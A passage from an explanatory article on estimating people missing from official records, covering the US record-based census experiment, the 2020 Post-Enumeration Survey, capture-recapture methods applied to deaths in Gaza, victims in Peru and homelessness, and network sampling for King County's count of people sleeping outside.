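2. They divided the result by the number of people who voted there. If a community centre had 60 phones on election day, 40 on a normal day and 1,000 voters, its coverage would be 2%.
3. They tested whether coverage was lower where more of the voters were over 65 or non-white.
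4. They repeated the test for 40 other weekdays. A similar pattern on those days would have suggested that the type of building was responsible, and not the voters.

Coverage was lower where voters were older (rank correlation −0.14) and where more of them were non-white (−0.11). Both correlations are weak, but both were more negative on election day than on any of the 40 other days. The two disadvantages also added up. If officials had handed out masks in proportion to SafeGraph's counts, the polling places with the oldest and most non-white voters would have received 13% of the masks instead of 21%, a shortfall of 37%. Those with the youngest and whitest voters would have received 33% instead of 25%.

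The result describes places, not individuals, and the counts were noisy. Polling places with about 20 extra phones had anywhere from 300 to 2,300 voters. The researchers left out schools because ordinary traffic there varied too much from day to day. They also had to assume that election day did not change the number of other visitors in a way related to the voters' age or race.

The bigger difficulty in completing a set of records is choosing what to compare them with. The voter records leave out everyone who did not or could not vote, so this audit could not detect people missing from both sources. The match of the 2010 census to other files had the same limitation.

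### A census made from records

The Census Bureau has tried something much more ambitious, which was to combine enough records to list the whole US population. An ordinary census starts with a list of addresses and asks who lives at each one. The experimental census started with people and worked out where each of them lived on 1 April 2020. Brown, Heggeness and Murray-Close (2023), in *Noncitizen Coverage and Its Effects on U.S. Population Statistics*, describe the steps:

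1. **Collect the records.** The Bureau gathered 31 sources from 2019 and 2020, including tax returns, Medicare files, housing programmes, immigration files and a commercial database. Several covered noncitizens and had never before gone into a general population estimate.
2. **Link them.** The Bureau gave each person a key, a code that stands for the same person in every file. Its standard key works only for people with a Social Security number or a taxpayer number, which the tax authority issues to people who owe tax but cannot get a Social Security number. For everyone else, staff grouped records that seemed to describe one person and gave each group an "enhanced" key. They then counted each key once.
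3. **Add children.** If a child was in none of the main sources, the Bureau placed them with a parent, using a file that links the two. It placed any remaining US-born children under two in their city of birth.
4. **Remove people who should not be there.** The Bureau dropped people who had died or left the country according to the records. It also dropped anyone linked to more than 12 addresses, because this usually means that several people's records have become mixed up.
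5. **Choose an address.** Many people had more than one. The Bureau used a random forest, a model that averages the answers of many decision trees, to estimate the chance that each address was the right one. It trained the model on people whose records it could compare with their answers to a 2018 survey. If a man had a 70% chance of living in Houston and a 30% chance of living in Laredo, he counted as 0.7 of a person in one and 0.3 in the other.

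The total from the records was 341.6 million people, 10.2 million (3.0%) more than the census. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Real-Time 2020 Administrative Record Census Simulation* (2023), the earlier official report, had put the difference at 2.3%. That simulation used only sources the Bureau could assemble on the census schedule, and the later paper added sources that arrived in 2021.

A comparison of individual entries shows larger differences than the totals do:

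| Millions of entries | Records | Census |
|---|---|---|
| Same person found in both | 267.1 | 267.1 |
| Repeat entries for one person | 0 | 5.8 |
| Dead or not resident, according to the records | 0 | 2.7 |
| Eligible, but not in recent records | 0 | 1.5 |
| No match found | 74.5 | 54.3 |
| Total | 341.6 | 331.4 |

The 54.3 million unmatched census entries had too little detail for the Bureau to give them a key. Many of these entries must describe people who are among the 74.5 million unmatched people in the records. Even if all of them did, about 20 million people in the records would have no census entry.

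Brown and colleagues estimated who these 20 million were by comparing the age, sex, Hispanic origin and county of the unmatched people in the census and in the records. By their estimate, 6.4 million were noncitizens. That is about a third of the people apparently missing from the census, although noncitizens were less than a tenth of the people in the records. About 13.4 million were citizens, so a drive to complete the census would have to look well beyond immigrants.

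Addresses may explain much of the gap for noncitizens. In the records, 19.8% of noncitizens and 5.7% of citizens had addresses that the Bureau could not link to any address where the census had sought answers. Census takers generally do not visit addresses missing from their list. The records count also exceeded the census count by 8.4% in six Texas border counties with many *colonias*, settlements where housing and addresses are often irregular.

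This does not prove that the census missed a fifth of noncitizens. The address in the records may sometimes be wrong, and noncitizens tend to appear in fewer sources, which makes their addresses less certain. Some may also have moved by April 2020 and answered the census elsewhere.

### What 31 sources can miss

Most of the sources added few people. Tax files contained 88.0% of everyone in the record-based census and were the only source for 60.8% of noncitizens whose legal status was unknown. People who work for cash and file no tax return could easily be missing from all 31 sources, as could people who crossed the border without meeting an official and have avoided the government since. The Bureau also had driver's licence data from only five states and data from a nutrition programme for mothers and young children from only 14.

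This unevenness resembles that of the registration drive that reached only district A. Brown found that the records tended to do better relative to the census in states that had supplied welfare or licence data. A funding formula based on the combined records might therefore reward a state for sharing its files.

The records worked less well in rural areas, giving lower totals than the census in Vermont, North Dakota, Wyoming and Montana. Schneider (2023), in *Simulation suggests 2020 census missed many noncitizens*, attributes this mainly to the use of post office boxes and rural route addresses. A post office box shows where someone collects mail, which may be some distance from their home. In an early version of the experiment, the Bureau could place 8.3 million people in a county but not at a particular address.

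The records were also poor at placing people in shared accommodation. Brown's early results put only 1.3 million people in "group quarters" such as prisons, nursing homes and student halls, 15.9% of the number in the census. Some of the others were probably recorded at a different address, such as a student's parents' house. This hardly affects the national total, but it matters a good deal to a university town whose funding depends on its population.

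The records can also wrongly include people who left the country without an official noting it, or count someone twice because they have two keys. The figure for temporary visa holders looks especially high, at 7.0 million against a government estimate of 3.2 million. Brown and colleagues reply that departures are unlikely to explain their main finding. They classed only 1.1 million of the 6.4 million noncitizens apparently missing from the census as temporary visa holders. They classed another 3.6 million as having unknown legal status, and most undocumented immigrants have lived in the country for a long time.

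That is a reasonable defence of the finding about noncitizens, but the national total depends heavily on which sources the Bureau uses. *Don't Leave Data on the Table* (Brown and Murray-Close, 2024) describes a later list built from more than 20 sources and limited to people with a standard key. The list contained 329.4 million people, two million fewer than the census. Adding people found only in the census raised the total to 336.0 million. The list and the census also gave different addresses for 16.3% of the people for whom both had one.

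So the best evidence supports combining records with a census more than it supports replacing the census with records. But even the combination may be hard to repeat. By August 2023, several of the agencies' data-sharing agreements were inactive, and Brown and colleagues warned that nobody could improve the 2020 figures or produce new ones unless the agencies renewed the agreements.

### Plans for the 2030 census

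In 2020, the Bureau used records to settle 4.6% of addresses in the official count. Visits to households that had not responded cost $5.6 billion, or 41% of the census budget, according to *Counting on Administrative Records* by PRB, a population research organisation. That is a strong financial reason to use records more, but using them also reduces accuracy. Brown and Murray-Close found that 9.0% of the people the Bureau had added from records were duplicates, compared with 2.1% of everyone with a key.

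For 2030, the Bureau plans to use records to identify addresses, match online responses to them and count more of the households that do not answer. It is also building a "demographic frame", a file organised around people instead of homes. PRB warns that recent immigrants who avoid government agencies will be missing from both the records and the census, and that some states are passing laws against sharing residents' data with the federal government.

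The Bureau planned to try many of its new methods in the 2026 Census Test, but scaled the test back in February 2026 after a review by its parent department, the Department of Commerce. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *2030 Census* (2026) that the Bureau had cut the sites from six to two, leaving Huntsville, Alabama, and Spartanburg, South Carolina. The Bureau had also removed or reduced 10 of the 19 planned test activities.

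Three of the activities the Bureau removed would have examined the input data, accuracy and results of its model for counting households from records. It also dropped a test of new ways to process addresses that lack an identifier, which might have helped with the rural addresses that caused trouble in 2020. It kept its tests of record linkage and of a file of personal characteristics.

The cuts also removed many of the people who would be most useful to include in a test of coverage. The Bureau had chosen the six sites partly to study hard-to-count groups, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Census Test* (2026), and the four it cancelled included tribal lands in Arizona and an area of western Texas. The revised test left out group quarters and offered its questionnaire only in English, although 2.9 million responses to the 2020 census came in other languages. The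 online version had 77 questions for a person living alone, compared with nine in 2020.

Bureau officials told GAO that the remaining test would focus on using postal workers as census takers and improving field operations. GAO asked the Department of Commerce why it had changed the focus and had received no answer by May 2026. Fieldwork ended on 31 August. GAO recommended that the Bureau test the abandoned methods before settling the design of the 2030 census. The department agreed and said it was still discussing plans for smaller tests. PRB expects that detailed plans for using records may not appear until 2029.

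In September 2026, the Trump administration proposed a rule that would leave unauthorised immigrants and others without permanent residence (a green card) out of the numbers used to redraw congressional districts (Schneider, 2026, *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered*). The Constitution requires a count of the "whole number of persons in each state" (Wang, 2026, *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*). Of the 6.4 million noncitizens whom the 2020 census apparently missed, Brown and colleagues classed only 1.1 million as permanent residents. To apply the rule, officials would need to know people's legal status, and they could use the immigration files that helped the Bureau find these people to exclude them.

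## Estimating the missing from overlapping lists

An estimate of the number of missing people does not identify any of them, so officials cannot use it to single anyone out, as they could with immigration files. The estimate is also enough for some purposes. To divide a grant fairly between districts A and B, the government needs to know that each has 1,000 residents, but not who B's 300 unrecorded residents are.

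Statisticians estimate how many people are missing from records by comparing incomplete lists of the same population. The less the lists overlap, the more people are probably on none of them. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They mark one catch, release it and see how many marked animals turn up in the next. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (Das, Kennedy and Jewell, 2021) traces the idea to John Graunt, who used it in the 1600s to estimate how many people in England had the plague. Laplace used it in 1802 to estimate the population of France.

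### Two lists and an empty cell

Suppose a city wants to know how many adults were homeless there in March. The benefit office has 600 claimants with no fixed address, the shelters registered 500 people, and 300 people appear on both lists.

| | In the shelter register | Not in the shelter register | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the benefit file | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Not in the benefit file | 200 | ? | ? |
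| Total | 500 | ? | ? |

The shelter register can be used to estimate how many homeless adults the benefit file misses. Of the 500 people in the register, 300 (60%) are also in the file. If using a shelter makes no difference to a person's chance of being in the benefit file, the file must hold about 60% of all homeless adults. The file lists 600 homeless adults, so the total is about 600 / 0.6 = 1,000. The two lists together name 800 people, so about 200 are on neither.

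In symbols, let *n* be the unknown total, and let *N*₁, *N*₂ and *N*₁₂ be the numbers on the first list, the second list and both. A person's chance of being on each list is *N*₁/*n* and *N*₂/*n*. If the lists are independent, the chance of being on both is the product of these, so

*N*₁₂ = *n* × (*N*₁/*n*) × (*N*₂/*n*), which gives *n* = *N*₁*N*₂ / *N*₁₂ = 600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000.

The empty cell can also be filled directly from the other three, as 300 × 200 / 300 = 200.

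The standard formula for sampling error gives a 95% interval of roughly 950 to 1,050. The interval widens quickly as the overlap shrinks. If only 60 people had been on both lists, the estimate would have been 5,000, with an interval of roughly 3,900 to 6,100.

These intervals allow only for chance. They also assume that the city has met five conditions.

The population must be closed, meaning that nobody joins or leaves it while the lists are being made. A register of deaths breaks this condition, since nobody on it can later visit a shelter. This reduces the overlap between the lists and inflates the estimated total. *A continuous-time Markov chain framework for population size estimation from multi-list data* (2026) calls such a list "absorbing".

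Records must be linked correctly across the lists. If the city's software misses 30 of the 300 true matches because of misspelt names, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,111. False matches lower the estimate.

The lists must contain no wrongful inclusions. Suppose 50 of the claimants found homes in February but the benefit office didn't update its file, and none of them used a shelter in March. Those 50 entries raise the estimate from 917 to 1,000. Dunne and Zhang, who designed a system for estimating Ireland's population each year from administrative files alone, handle this by trimming the register. If trimming also removes some genuine people, the estimate barely changes as long as they are removed at random, because the list and the overlap shrink in the same proportion.

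The estimate assumes that the lists are independent. If people who avoid shelters also tend to avoid the benefit office, more than 200 people are on neither list and the estimate is too low, an error known as correlation bias.

Finally, everyone must have some chance of being recorded. If neither the benefit office nor the shelters accept people without legal residence, those people cannot appear on either list and the estimate leaves them out.

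### How the US checks its census

Dual-system estimation is capture-recapture with two lists, usually a census and a follow-up survey. The US Census Bureau uses it in its Post-Enumeration Survey. The National Academies describe the process, which in 2020 went roughly as follows:

1. **List the addresses again.** Staff listed 161,000 addresses in a sample of blocks without using the census's master address list. A home missing from the master list could therefore still enter the survey.
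2. **Interview the residents.** Interviewers asked who had lived at each address on 1 April 2020, and completed 114,000 interviews. The people they recorded form the "P-sample".
3. **Check the census entries.** The Bureau also took the census entries for a sample of the same blocks, covering about 397,000 people, and looked for duplicates and other wrongful inclusions. These entries form the "E-sample".
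4. **Match the two samples.** Staff looked for each surveyed person in the census. They went back to some homes to settle doubtful cases, and imputed an answer for any that remained.
5. **Group people.** The Bureau allowed for differences in coverage between, for example, owners and renters or one ethnic group and another.
6. **Calculate the total.** The estimated population is the number of correct census entries, multiplied by the number of people in the survey and divided by the number of matches. The Bureau then subtracts the census count to get the net undercount.

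Grouping matters because two lists can be independent within each group but not overall. Das and colleagues give an example with two regions, here with 500 people in each. In one region, the census finds 90% of people and the survey finds 10%. In the other, these rates are reversed. Each source finds 500 people in total, and 90 people are in both. A single calculation for everyone gives 500 × 500 / 90, or 2,778 people, nearly three times the true total of 1,000. A separate calculation for each region correctly gives 500 for each.

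The census and the survey tend to miss the same people, such as renters, so a single calculation for the whole population gives too low a total. The Bureau used to sort people into groups and calculate a rate for each. More recently it has used logistic regression, which estimates each person's chance of being counted from several characteristics at once. To estimate coverage for a particular place, it generally has to apply national rates for each kind of person. This assumes that coverage doesn't vary by place within a group (the synthetic assumption).

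### What the survey found in 2020

The survey found a net undercount of 0.24%, or 782,000 people, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) reports much larger errors for particular groups. In this table, a minus sign means a net overcount.

| | Net undercount, 2010 | Net undercount, 2020 | Omissions, 2020 |
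|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.01% | 0.24% | 5.8% |
| Black | 2.06% | 3.30% | 10.2% |
| Hispanic | 1.54% | 4.99% | 10.5% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native, on reservations | 4.88% | 5.64% | 13.5% |
| Non-Hispanic White | −0.83% | −1.64% | 3.5% |
| Asian | 0.00% | −2.62% | 3.5% |

The Hispanic undercount more than tripled. The increases for Black people and for residents of reservations were within the margin of error. Renters had a net undercount of 1.48%, and homeowners had a net overcount of 0.43%.

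The Bureau estimated that the 2020 census had 18.8 million omissions. The national total was still nearly right because the census also contained about 7.1 million duplicates and other wrongful inclusions, and about 11.0 million imputed people, whom the Bureau added without usable information about them as individuals. Some of the imputed people probably stood in for omitted people. But even if all of them did, 7.8 million omitted people would still have had no entry of any kind.

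The survey also shows how accurate each way of counting people was. When census takers had to rely on a neighbour or landlord, 87.4% of the entries were correct, compared with 94.5% of the entries the Bureau made from administrative records. The survey classed 4.3% of the entries made from records as duplicates. That is about half the 9.0% that Brown and Murray-Close found with a different method, but still well above the 1.6% for the census as a whole.

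The 2020 survey was weaker than the one in 2010. Because of the pandemic, interviews began in late September, almost six months after the date people were asked about. Interviewers got no response from 16.8% of occupied homes, up from 3.6%. The share of surveyed people whom staff could not clearly classify as matched or unmatched rose from 1.9% to 5.6%. The published margins of error cover only sampling error, not mistakes in matching.

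Small mistakes in matching could change the national result. The survey estimated that 94.2% of people matched to the census. If the true share were one percentage point lower, the estimated population would be about 1.1% higher, a change more than four times the size of the national undercount. The gap of 6.6 percentage points between Hispanic and White residents is harder to attribute to matching errors, which would have had to be much more common for one group than for the other.

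### Demographic analysis, the second check

The Bureau's other check on the census is demographic analysis, which uses no survey or matching. For people born since 1945, analysts add up births, subtract deaths and add net immigration. For older people, whose birth records have gaps, they start from Medicare enrolment. They then compare the result with the census.

Births and deaths are well recorded, but immigration is not, so the Bureau publishes three versions of its estimate. The low version implied that the 2020 census had overcounted the population by 0.22%. The middle version implied an undercount of 0.35%, and the high version an undercount of 1.21%. The survey's estimate, an undercount of 0.24%, lies within this range.

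The two checks disagree about young children. The survey found a net undercount of 2.79% for children under five, while the middle estimate from demographic analysis was 5.4%. Parents who leave a baby off the census form may well forget to mention the baby to an interviewer too, which would make the survey underestimate the undercount. Demographic analysis avoids this problem by using birth certificates. The National Academies generally consider it more accurate for age and sex.

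The checks also give different results for young adults. The survey found that the census undercounted men aged 18 to 29 by 2.25%, whereas the middle version of demographic analysis found almost no error. The survey does not cover student halls, where the census had serious problems, so the two checks did not measure quite the same population.

Demographic analysis gives figures for the whole country but not for states, and it cannot separate omissions from wrongful inclusions. It is also of little help with the largest change the survey found. Its estimates for Hispanic children under five range from a slight overcount to a 14% undercount, mainly because the low version counts a baby as Hispanic only if the mother is, while the high version also counts babies whose father is Hispanic.

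### Three or more lists

With only two lists, an analyst cannot tell whether the lists are independent, because there are three known counts and four unknowns: the total, each list's coverage and the strength of the link between the lists. With a third list, the analyst can check whether, among the people on it, the other two lists overlap more or less than chance would suggest.

The statistician Stephen Fienberg set out the standard way of using this information in 1972. With three lists, a person can have one of eight patterns of membership, from being on all three to being on none. Let *a*, *b* and *c* equal 1 if a person is on the first, second or third list, and 0 if not. Fienberg's log-linear model describes the expected number of people with each pattern as

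log *m* = *u* + *u*₁*a* + *u*₂*b* + *u*₃*c* + *u*₁₂*ab* + *u*₁₃*ac* + *u*₂₃*bc* + *u*₁₂₃*abc*.

The terms *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ reflect the size of each list. The terms with two numbers, called interactions, measure how much being on one list raises or lowers the chance of being on another. The last term, the highest-order interaction, lets the link between two lists depend on whether a person is on the third.

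The model has eight terms but the analyst has only seven counts, because nobody can count the people on no list. The usual solution is to assume that the last term is zero. Writing *n*₁₁₀ for the number of people on the first two lists but not the third, and so on, the unseen number is then

*n*₀₀₀ = (*n*₁₁₁ × *n*₁₀₀ × *n*₀₁₀ × *n*₀₀₁) / (*n*₁₁₀ × *n*₁₀₁ × *n*₀₁₁).

For any number of lists, the estimate is the product of the counts for people on an odd number of lists, divided by the product of the counts for people on an even number. With two lists, this gives the 300 × 200 / 300 in the homelessness example.

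*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) contains a full set of counts for deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. Hospitals recorded some of these deaths, relatives reported some in an online survey, and researchers collected others from obituaries on social media.

| Source of the record | Deaths |
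|---|---|
| Hospital only | 19,048 |
| Survey only | 5,104 |
| Obituary only | 1,469 |
| Hospital and survey | 1,929 |
| Hospital and obituary | 1,173 |
| Survey and obituary | 351 |
| All three | 197 |
| Total recorded | 29,271 |

If the lists in each pair were independent, every pair should give about the same total. But the hospital and survey lists give about 80,000 deaths, the hospital and obituary lists 52,000, and the survey and obituary lists 44,000, so at least some of the pairs must be dependent. Fienberg's model, which allows for such dependence, gives 35,425 unrecorded deaths, for a total of 64,696.

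Among deaths with an obituary, the odds that a death is in the survey are 30% lower if a hospital also recorded it, perhaps because families saw less need to report it again. The formula assumes that the odds are also 30% lower among deaths without an obituary. This is an identifying assumption, an untestable assumption that links the people on the lists to those missing from all of them. It is weaker than assuming that the lists are independent, but the result still depends heavily on it.

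*Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (You, van der Laan and colleagues, 2021) compares this assumption with alternatives. One alternative also sets the last term of the model to zero, but the terms add up to the counts themselves instead of their logarithms. For Gaza, this would give 22,365 unrecorded deaths instead of 35,425, and 51,636 deaths in total. Both versions fit the seven counts perfectly, so the data give no reason to choose between them. The paper recommends using an assumption that analysts know to be true from the way the lists were made.

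Adding lists doesn't always help. With five lists there are 31 observable patterns, and the formula fails if any pattern has no people in it, because it then multiplies or divides by zero. You et al. use machine learning to fill such gaps from similar patterns.

### Allowing for many characteristics

The example of the two regions showed why analysts should compare people with similar characteristics. But if the city splits its 800 recorded homeless adults by age, sex, district and nationality, it will soon have groups in which nobody is on both lists. Das and colleagues use all these characteristics without forming separate groups. They assume conditional independence, which means that two of the lists are independent among people with the same recorded characteristics, written *x*.

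Among recorded people with characteristics *x*, let *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₁₂ be the shares who are on the first list, the second list and both. The chance that someone with those characteristics is on at least one list is then

*γ* = *q*₁₂ / (*q*₁ × *q*₂).

Of the 800 people in the homelessness example, 75% are in the benefit file, 62.5% in the shelter register and 37.5% in both. *γ* is therefore 0.8, so each recorded person stands for 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 people, and the 800 together stand for 1,000. When *γ* varies with people's characteristics, someone from a poorly recorded group stands for more people than someone from a well-recorded one.

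A machine-learning model can predict the three shares for each person, but its errors affect the estimated total. Suppose it predicts 72%, 60% and 32% instead of 75%, 62.5% and 37.5%. Each recorded person then stands for 1.35 people, and the estimated total is 1,080.

The doubly robust estimator of Das and colleagues reduces this error by multiplying each person's 1/*γ* by

*Y*₁/*q*₁ + *Y*₂/*q*₂ − *Y*₁*Y*₂/*q*₁₂,

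where the *q*s are the model's predictions, and *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are 1 if the person is actually on that list and 0 if not. When the predictions are right, each of the three fractions averages 1, so the whole expression averages 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and changes nothing. In the example, the model has predicted too little overlap, and the expression averages 0.91. The total falls from 1,080 to 984, so the error shrinks from 80 people to 16.

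The estimator is called doubly robust because the estimated total can still be accurate when some of the predictions are poor. It needs good predictions for at least one of the two lists, and for either the overlap or *γ*. In simulations with 5,000 people, its 95% intervals contained the true total about 95% of the time over a wide range of prediction errors. The uncorrected method's intervals did much worse over the same range. The estimator does not correct for any dependence between the lists that remains among people with the same characteristics.

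Das and colleagues applied it to the internal conflict in Peru between 1980 and 2000. The lists named 24,692 people who had been killed or had disappeared. The truth commission had mostly recorded killings, while the public defender and human rights groups had mostly recorded disappearances. They estimated a total of 68,874 victims, with a 95% interval of 58,543 to 79,204. This is close to the 69,000 that the commission's statisticians had estimated in 2003, but another researcher, who left out many areas, had estimated 48,000.

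The method requires data on people's characteristics, which administrative records often leave blank. In the Gaza data, two-thirds of the deaths known only from an obituary lacked an age or a month. Dulce Rubio and colleagues extended the estimator to handle these missing values. In their simulations of a population of 5,000, filling in the blanks before estimating led to errors of more than 800 people when many values were missing. They estimate 59,441 deaths in Gaza, with an interval of 50,708 to 68,173. Jamaluddine and colleagues had earlier estimated 64,260 from the same lists. The Ministry of Health's count for the period was 37,877, which is below the lower end of both studies' intervals.

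### Using an agency's own files

An agency with benefit, health and shelter files could estimate how many homeless people are in none of them as follows:

1. Choose a definition and a period, such as adults without a home at any time in March.
2. Find everyone in each file who meets the definition, and remove duplicates and people who have died or moved away.
3. Remove referrals. If a shelter signs all its residents up for benefits, their entries in the benefit file are not a separate chance of being recorded.
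4. Link the files by name, date of birth and sex, and have staff check a sample of the matches.
5. Count the people with each of the seven patterns, by district if the numbers allow.
6. Estimate the unseen number with several models, and publish the whole range of results.

The software is free. *drpop* (2021), for example, describes a package for the statistical language R that calculates doubly robust estimates. Getting permission to link the files and deciding what to count are harder than obtaining the software.

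New York State's health department has made a very similar estimate for opioid use disorder. Bradley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of methodological practices used in capture–recapture population size estimation*, linked ambulance, hospital and prescription records for 2020, and in some versions death certificates. They estimated the number of adults under 65 with the disorder using eight combinations of methodological choices. With the strictest set, they found 124,553 people in the records and estimated a total of 565,233, or 4.6% of adults in that age range. With the loosest set, the estimate was 1.2 million, or 9.9%.

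Most of the difference came from the definition. The loose definition included anyone with a single overdose, so it could include people who had used cocaine contaminated with fentanyl but had no opioid disorder. The strict definition required two incidents or a diagnosis. Bradley and colleagues also recommend leaving out death certificates, because they violate the closed-population condition, and removing the hospital record when an ambulance brought the patient in.

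With these choices, they estimated that 648,026 adults of all ages had the disorder and that 20% of them were receiving medication for it. The share was 23.5% in New York City and 18.3% in the rest of the state, so a health department could use the estimates to decide where to expand treatment. The estimates also affect which age group appears most at risk. In the city, 227 people aged 18 to 29 died of opioid overdoses, compared with 1,345 people aged 30 to 64, but the younger group had 12.6 deaths per 1,000 people estimated to have the disorder and the older group had 8.3. Some of the younger people who died may have been occasional users without the disorder, which would inflate the younger group's rate.

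Results are much less reliable when the lists barely overlap. *Estimating the scale of hospital admissions for people experiencing homelessness in England* (Luchenski, Böhning and colleagues, 2025) treated three signs of homelessness in hospital records as three lists: having no fixed address, being registered with a doctor's practice for homeless people, and having a diagnosis code for homelessness. Of the 34,790 admissions in 2017/18 with at least one sign, only 162 had all three. Averaging three models gave an estimated total of 176,342 admissions, with an interval of 164,031 to 188,654.

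That interval is far too narrow because the three models implied totals of about 85,000, 122,000 and 264,000, and averaging them does not remove that disagreement. Luchenski and colleagues urge caution and advise against applying their fivefold correction to other data. The study is good evidence that hospitals fail to record many homeless patients, but it does not reliably estimate the number.

The Netherlands uses capture-recapture for its official homelessness figures. The statistics office links records of people with a postal address at a shelter, people on welfare without a fixed address, and homeless people known to the probation service. Statistics Netherlands' *30.6 thousand homeless people in the Netherlands* reports that about 9,000 people were in these registers at the start of 2023, roughly 30% of the estimated total. The office could not produce a figure for 2019 because one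 source was missing. NL Times (2025) reports an estimate of 33,000 for January 2024.

Statistics Netherlands limits that estimate to people between 18 and 65 because younger and older people cannot normally appear in the welfare register. It also leaves out people who are in the country illegally and asylum seekers who have exhausted their appeals, because neither group is in the national population database.

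## Reaching unlisted people through the people they know

The Dutch estimate leaves out people who cannot appear on any of its lists, but many of them know others in the same position. Respondent-driven sampling is a survey method in which participants recruit people they know, and researchers weight the answers by how many contacts in the group each participant has. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn proposed it in a 1997 article, which Columbia Public Health's *Respondent-Driven Sampling* lists as the seminal one. Researchers have used it mainly to study groups at high risk of HIV, such as sex workers and people who inject drugs, because there is no list of them to sample from.

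A typical survey goes like this:

1. **Choose seeds.** Researchers pick a few people to start with, often through outreach workers.
2. **Interview them.** One question is how many other members of the population they know. Another might be whether they are on a certain register.
3. **Hand out coupons.** Each participant receives numbered coupons, usually three, to give to people they know. With only one coupon each, the survey would soon stop, because many participants recruit nobody.
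4. **Interview whoever brings a coupon.** Researchers pay these people for the interview, usually pay their recruiters too, and give them coupons of their own.
5. **Repeat.** The people whom the seeds recruit form the first wave, their recruits form the second, and so on. Researchers stop when the sample is large enough or when its make-up no longer changes from one wave to the next.

Participants do not have to give anyone's name. A woman without papers who receives a coupon can decide for herself whether to come forward.

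### Why well-connected people turn up too often

The statistical theory treats recruitment as a random walk. Imagine a single coupon that each holder passes to one of their contacts, chosen at random. Verdery, Mouw and colleagues (2015), in *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling*, set out what happens in a network where everyone is connected, directly or through others. After many steps, the chance that person *j* holds the coupon is

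*π*ⱼ = *d*ⱼ / 2*m*,

where *d*ⱼ is the number of contacts that person has and *m* is the number of ties in the whole network. The starting point no longer matters, which is why researchers can pick seeds by convenience if the chains are long enough.

The formula holds because the coupon is equally likely to cross any tie in either direction. Someone with *d* ties has the coupon with probability *d*/2*m* and passes it along any particular tie with probability 1/*d*, so it crosses that tie with probability 1/2*m*. A person with 12 ties therefore receives the coupon three times as often as a person with four.

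To correct for this, researchers give each participant a weight of 1/*d*. Let *y* be 1 for participants with some trait and 0 for the rest. The Volz–Heckathorn estimator, published in 2008, is

estimated share = Σ(*y*ᵢ/*d*ᵢ) / Σ(1/*d*ᵢ).

Suppose a survey reaches 100 people. Forty are not on a benefit register and have 4 contacts each, and sixty are on it and have 12 contacts each. The unrecorded share of the sample is 40%. If each person is weighted by one divided by their number of contacts, the unrecorded people contribute 40/4 = 10 and the recorded people 60/12 = 5, so the estimated unrecorded share is 10/15, or 67%.

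### From a share to a total

The survey gives only a share, but a register of known size can turn it into a total. In the service multiplier method, researchers divide the number of people who used a service, *M*, by the estimated share of the population who used it, *P*:

*N* = *M* / *P*.

If the register has 5,000 names and a third of the population is on it, the population is 15,000, of whom 10,000 are unrecorded. Using the unweighted share on the register, 60%, would instead give a population of 8,333, with 3,333 unrecorded.

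In a population of 15,000, the 10,000 unrecorded people have 40,000 contacts in total and the 5,000 recorded people have 60,000, so a random walk would meet unrecorded people 40% of the time, the same share as in the survey.

The multiplier method is the two-list calculation with the survey as the second list, so it also requires the two lists to be independent. After weighting, people on the register must be no more likely than others to join the survey.

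### Counting people who sleep outside in King County

King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, has used network sampling since 2022 to count people who sleep outdoors, in vehicles or in other places not meant for sleeping. The US government requires this count at least every two years. Before 2022, about 1,000 volunteers went out on one January night and counted the people they could see. *Network Sampling Methods for Estimating Social Networks, Population Percentages, and Totals* (Almquist, Hazel and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in New York suggesting that 30% to 40% of people sleeping outside were in places where counters would have struggled to see them.

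For the 2022 count, the King County Regional Homelessness Authority (KCRHA) ran nine interview sites from 9 March to 6 April. The interviewers were volunteers from a coalition of people who had been homeless. They paid $25 for a completed survey and gave each participant three coupons with bus tickets. They interviewed 671 people, and the longest recruitment chain had eight waves.

Shelter records took the place of the register. If *S* is the number of people in shelters and *u* is the estimated share of all homeless people who are outside, then

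people outside = *S* × *u* / (1 − *u*).

There were 5,683 people in shelters. The published estimate of 7,685 people outside shelters (95% interval 6,816 to 8,555) is 57.5% of the combined total.

The last one-night count, in 2020, found 5,578 people outside. Nobody did one in 2022, so Almquist and colleagues used the counts since 2007 to forecast what a 2022 count would have found. Their forecast was 6,819, with an interval of 5,277 to 8,360. They considered the overlap between the two intervals strong evidence that the methods would agree.

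This comparison is weaker than they suggest. The forecast interval is so wide that many different results would have overlapped with it. Close agreement would also be a bad sign if the old count missed as many people as the New York experiments imply, because the true number would then have been about 9,700 to 11,400. An earlier trial in Nashville has the same problem: researchers used 246 interviews to estimate that 535 people were sleeping outside, with an interval of 209 to 914, and the official figure of 584 came from a one-night count.

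King County has repeated the survey twice. KCRHA's *2026 King County Point-in-Time Count and Housing Inventory Count* (2026) gives the results, and KCRHA's *2026 Unsheltered Point-in-Time Count* (2026) gives the number of sites.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | One-night count | Network sample | Network sample | Network sample |
| Interview sites | None | 9 | 20 | 28 |
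| People outside | 5,578 | 7,685 | 9,810 | 11,829 |
| People in shelters | 6,173 | 5,683 | 7,058 | 6,536 |

The estimated number of people living outside rose by 54% between 2022 and 2026, but the survey also changed. In 2026 it had more than 2,000 responses, a mobile van and a drop-in centre for families. KCRHA's *2026 Point-in-Time Count FAQs* (2026) lists the additional sites, high rents and a shortage of shelter beds among the reasons for the latest increase. The share of respondents who identified as White also rose substantially, and KCRHA had not yet worked out whether this was a real change or a result of its methods.

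In the University of Washington's *Counting Those Living Unsheltered* (2026), Zack Almquist, who leads the university's work on the count, defended the 2026 figures: "We are seeing more clearly a population that has long been undercounted." That is a good reason to prefer the new figures, but if each survey reaches people the last one missed, the estimate will rise even when homelessness does not.

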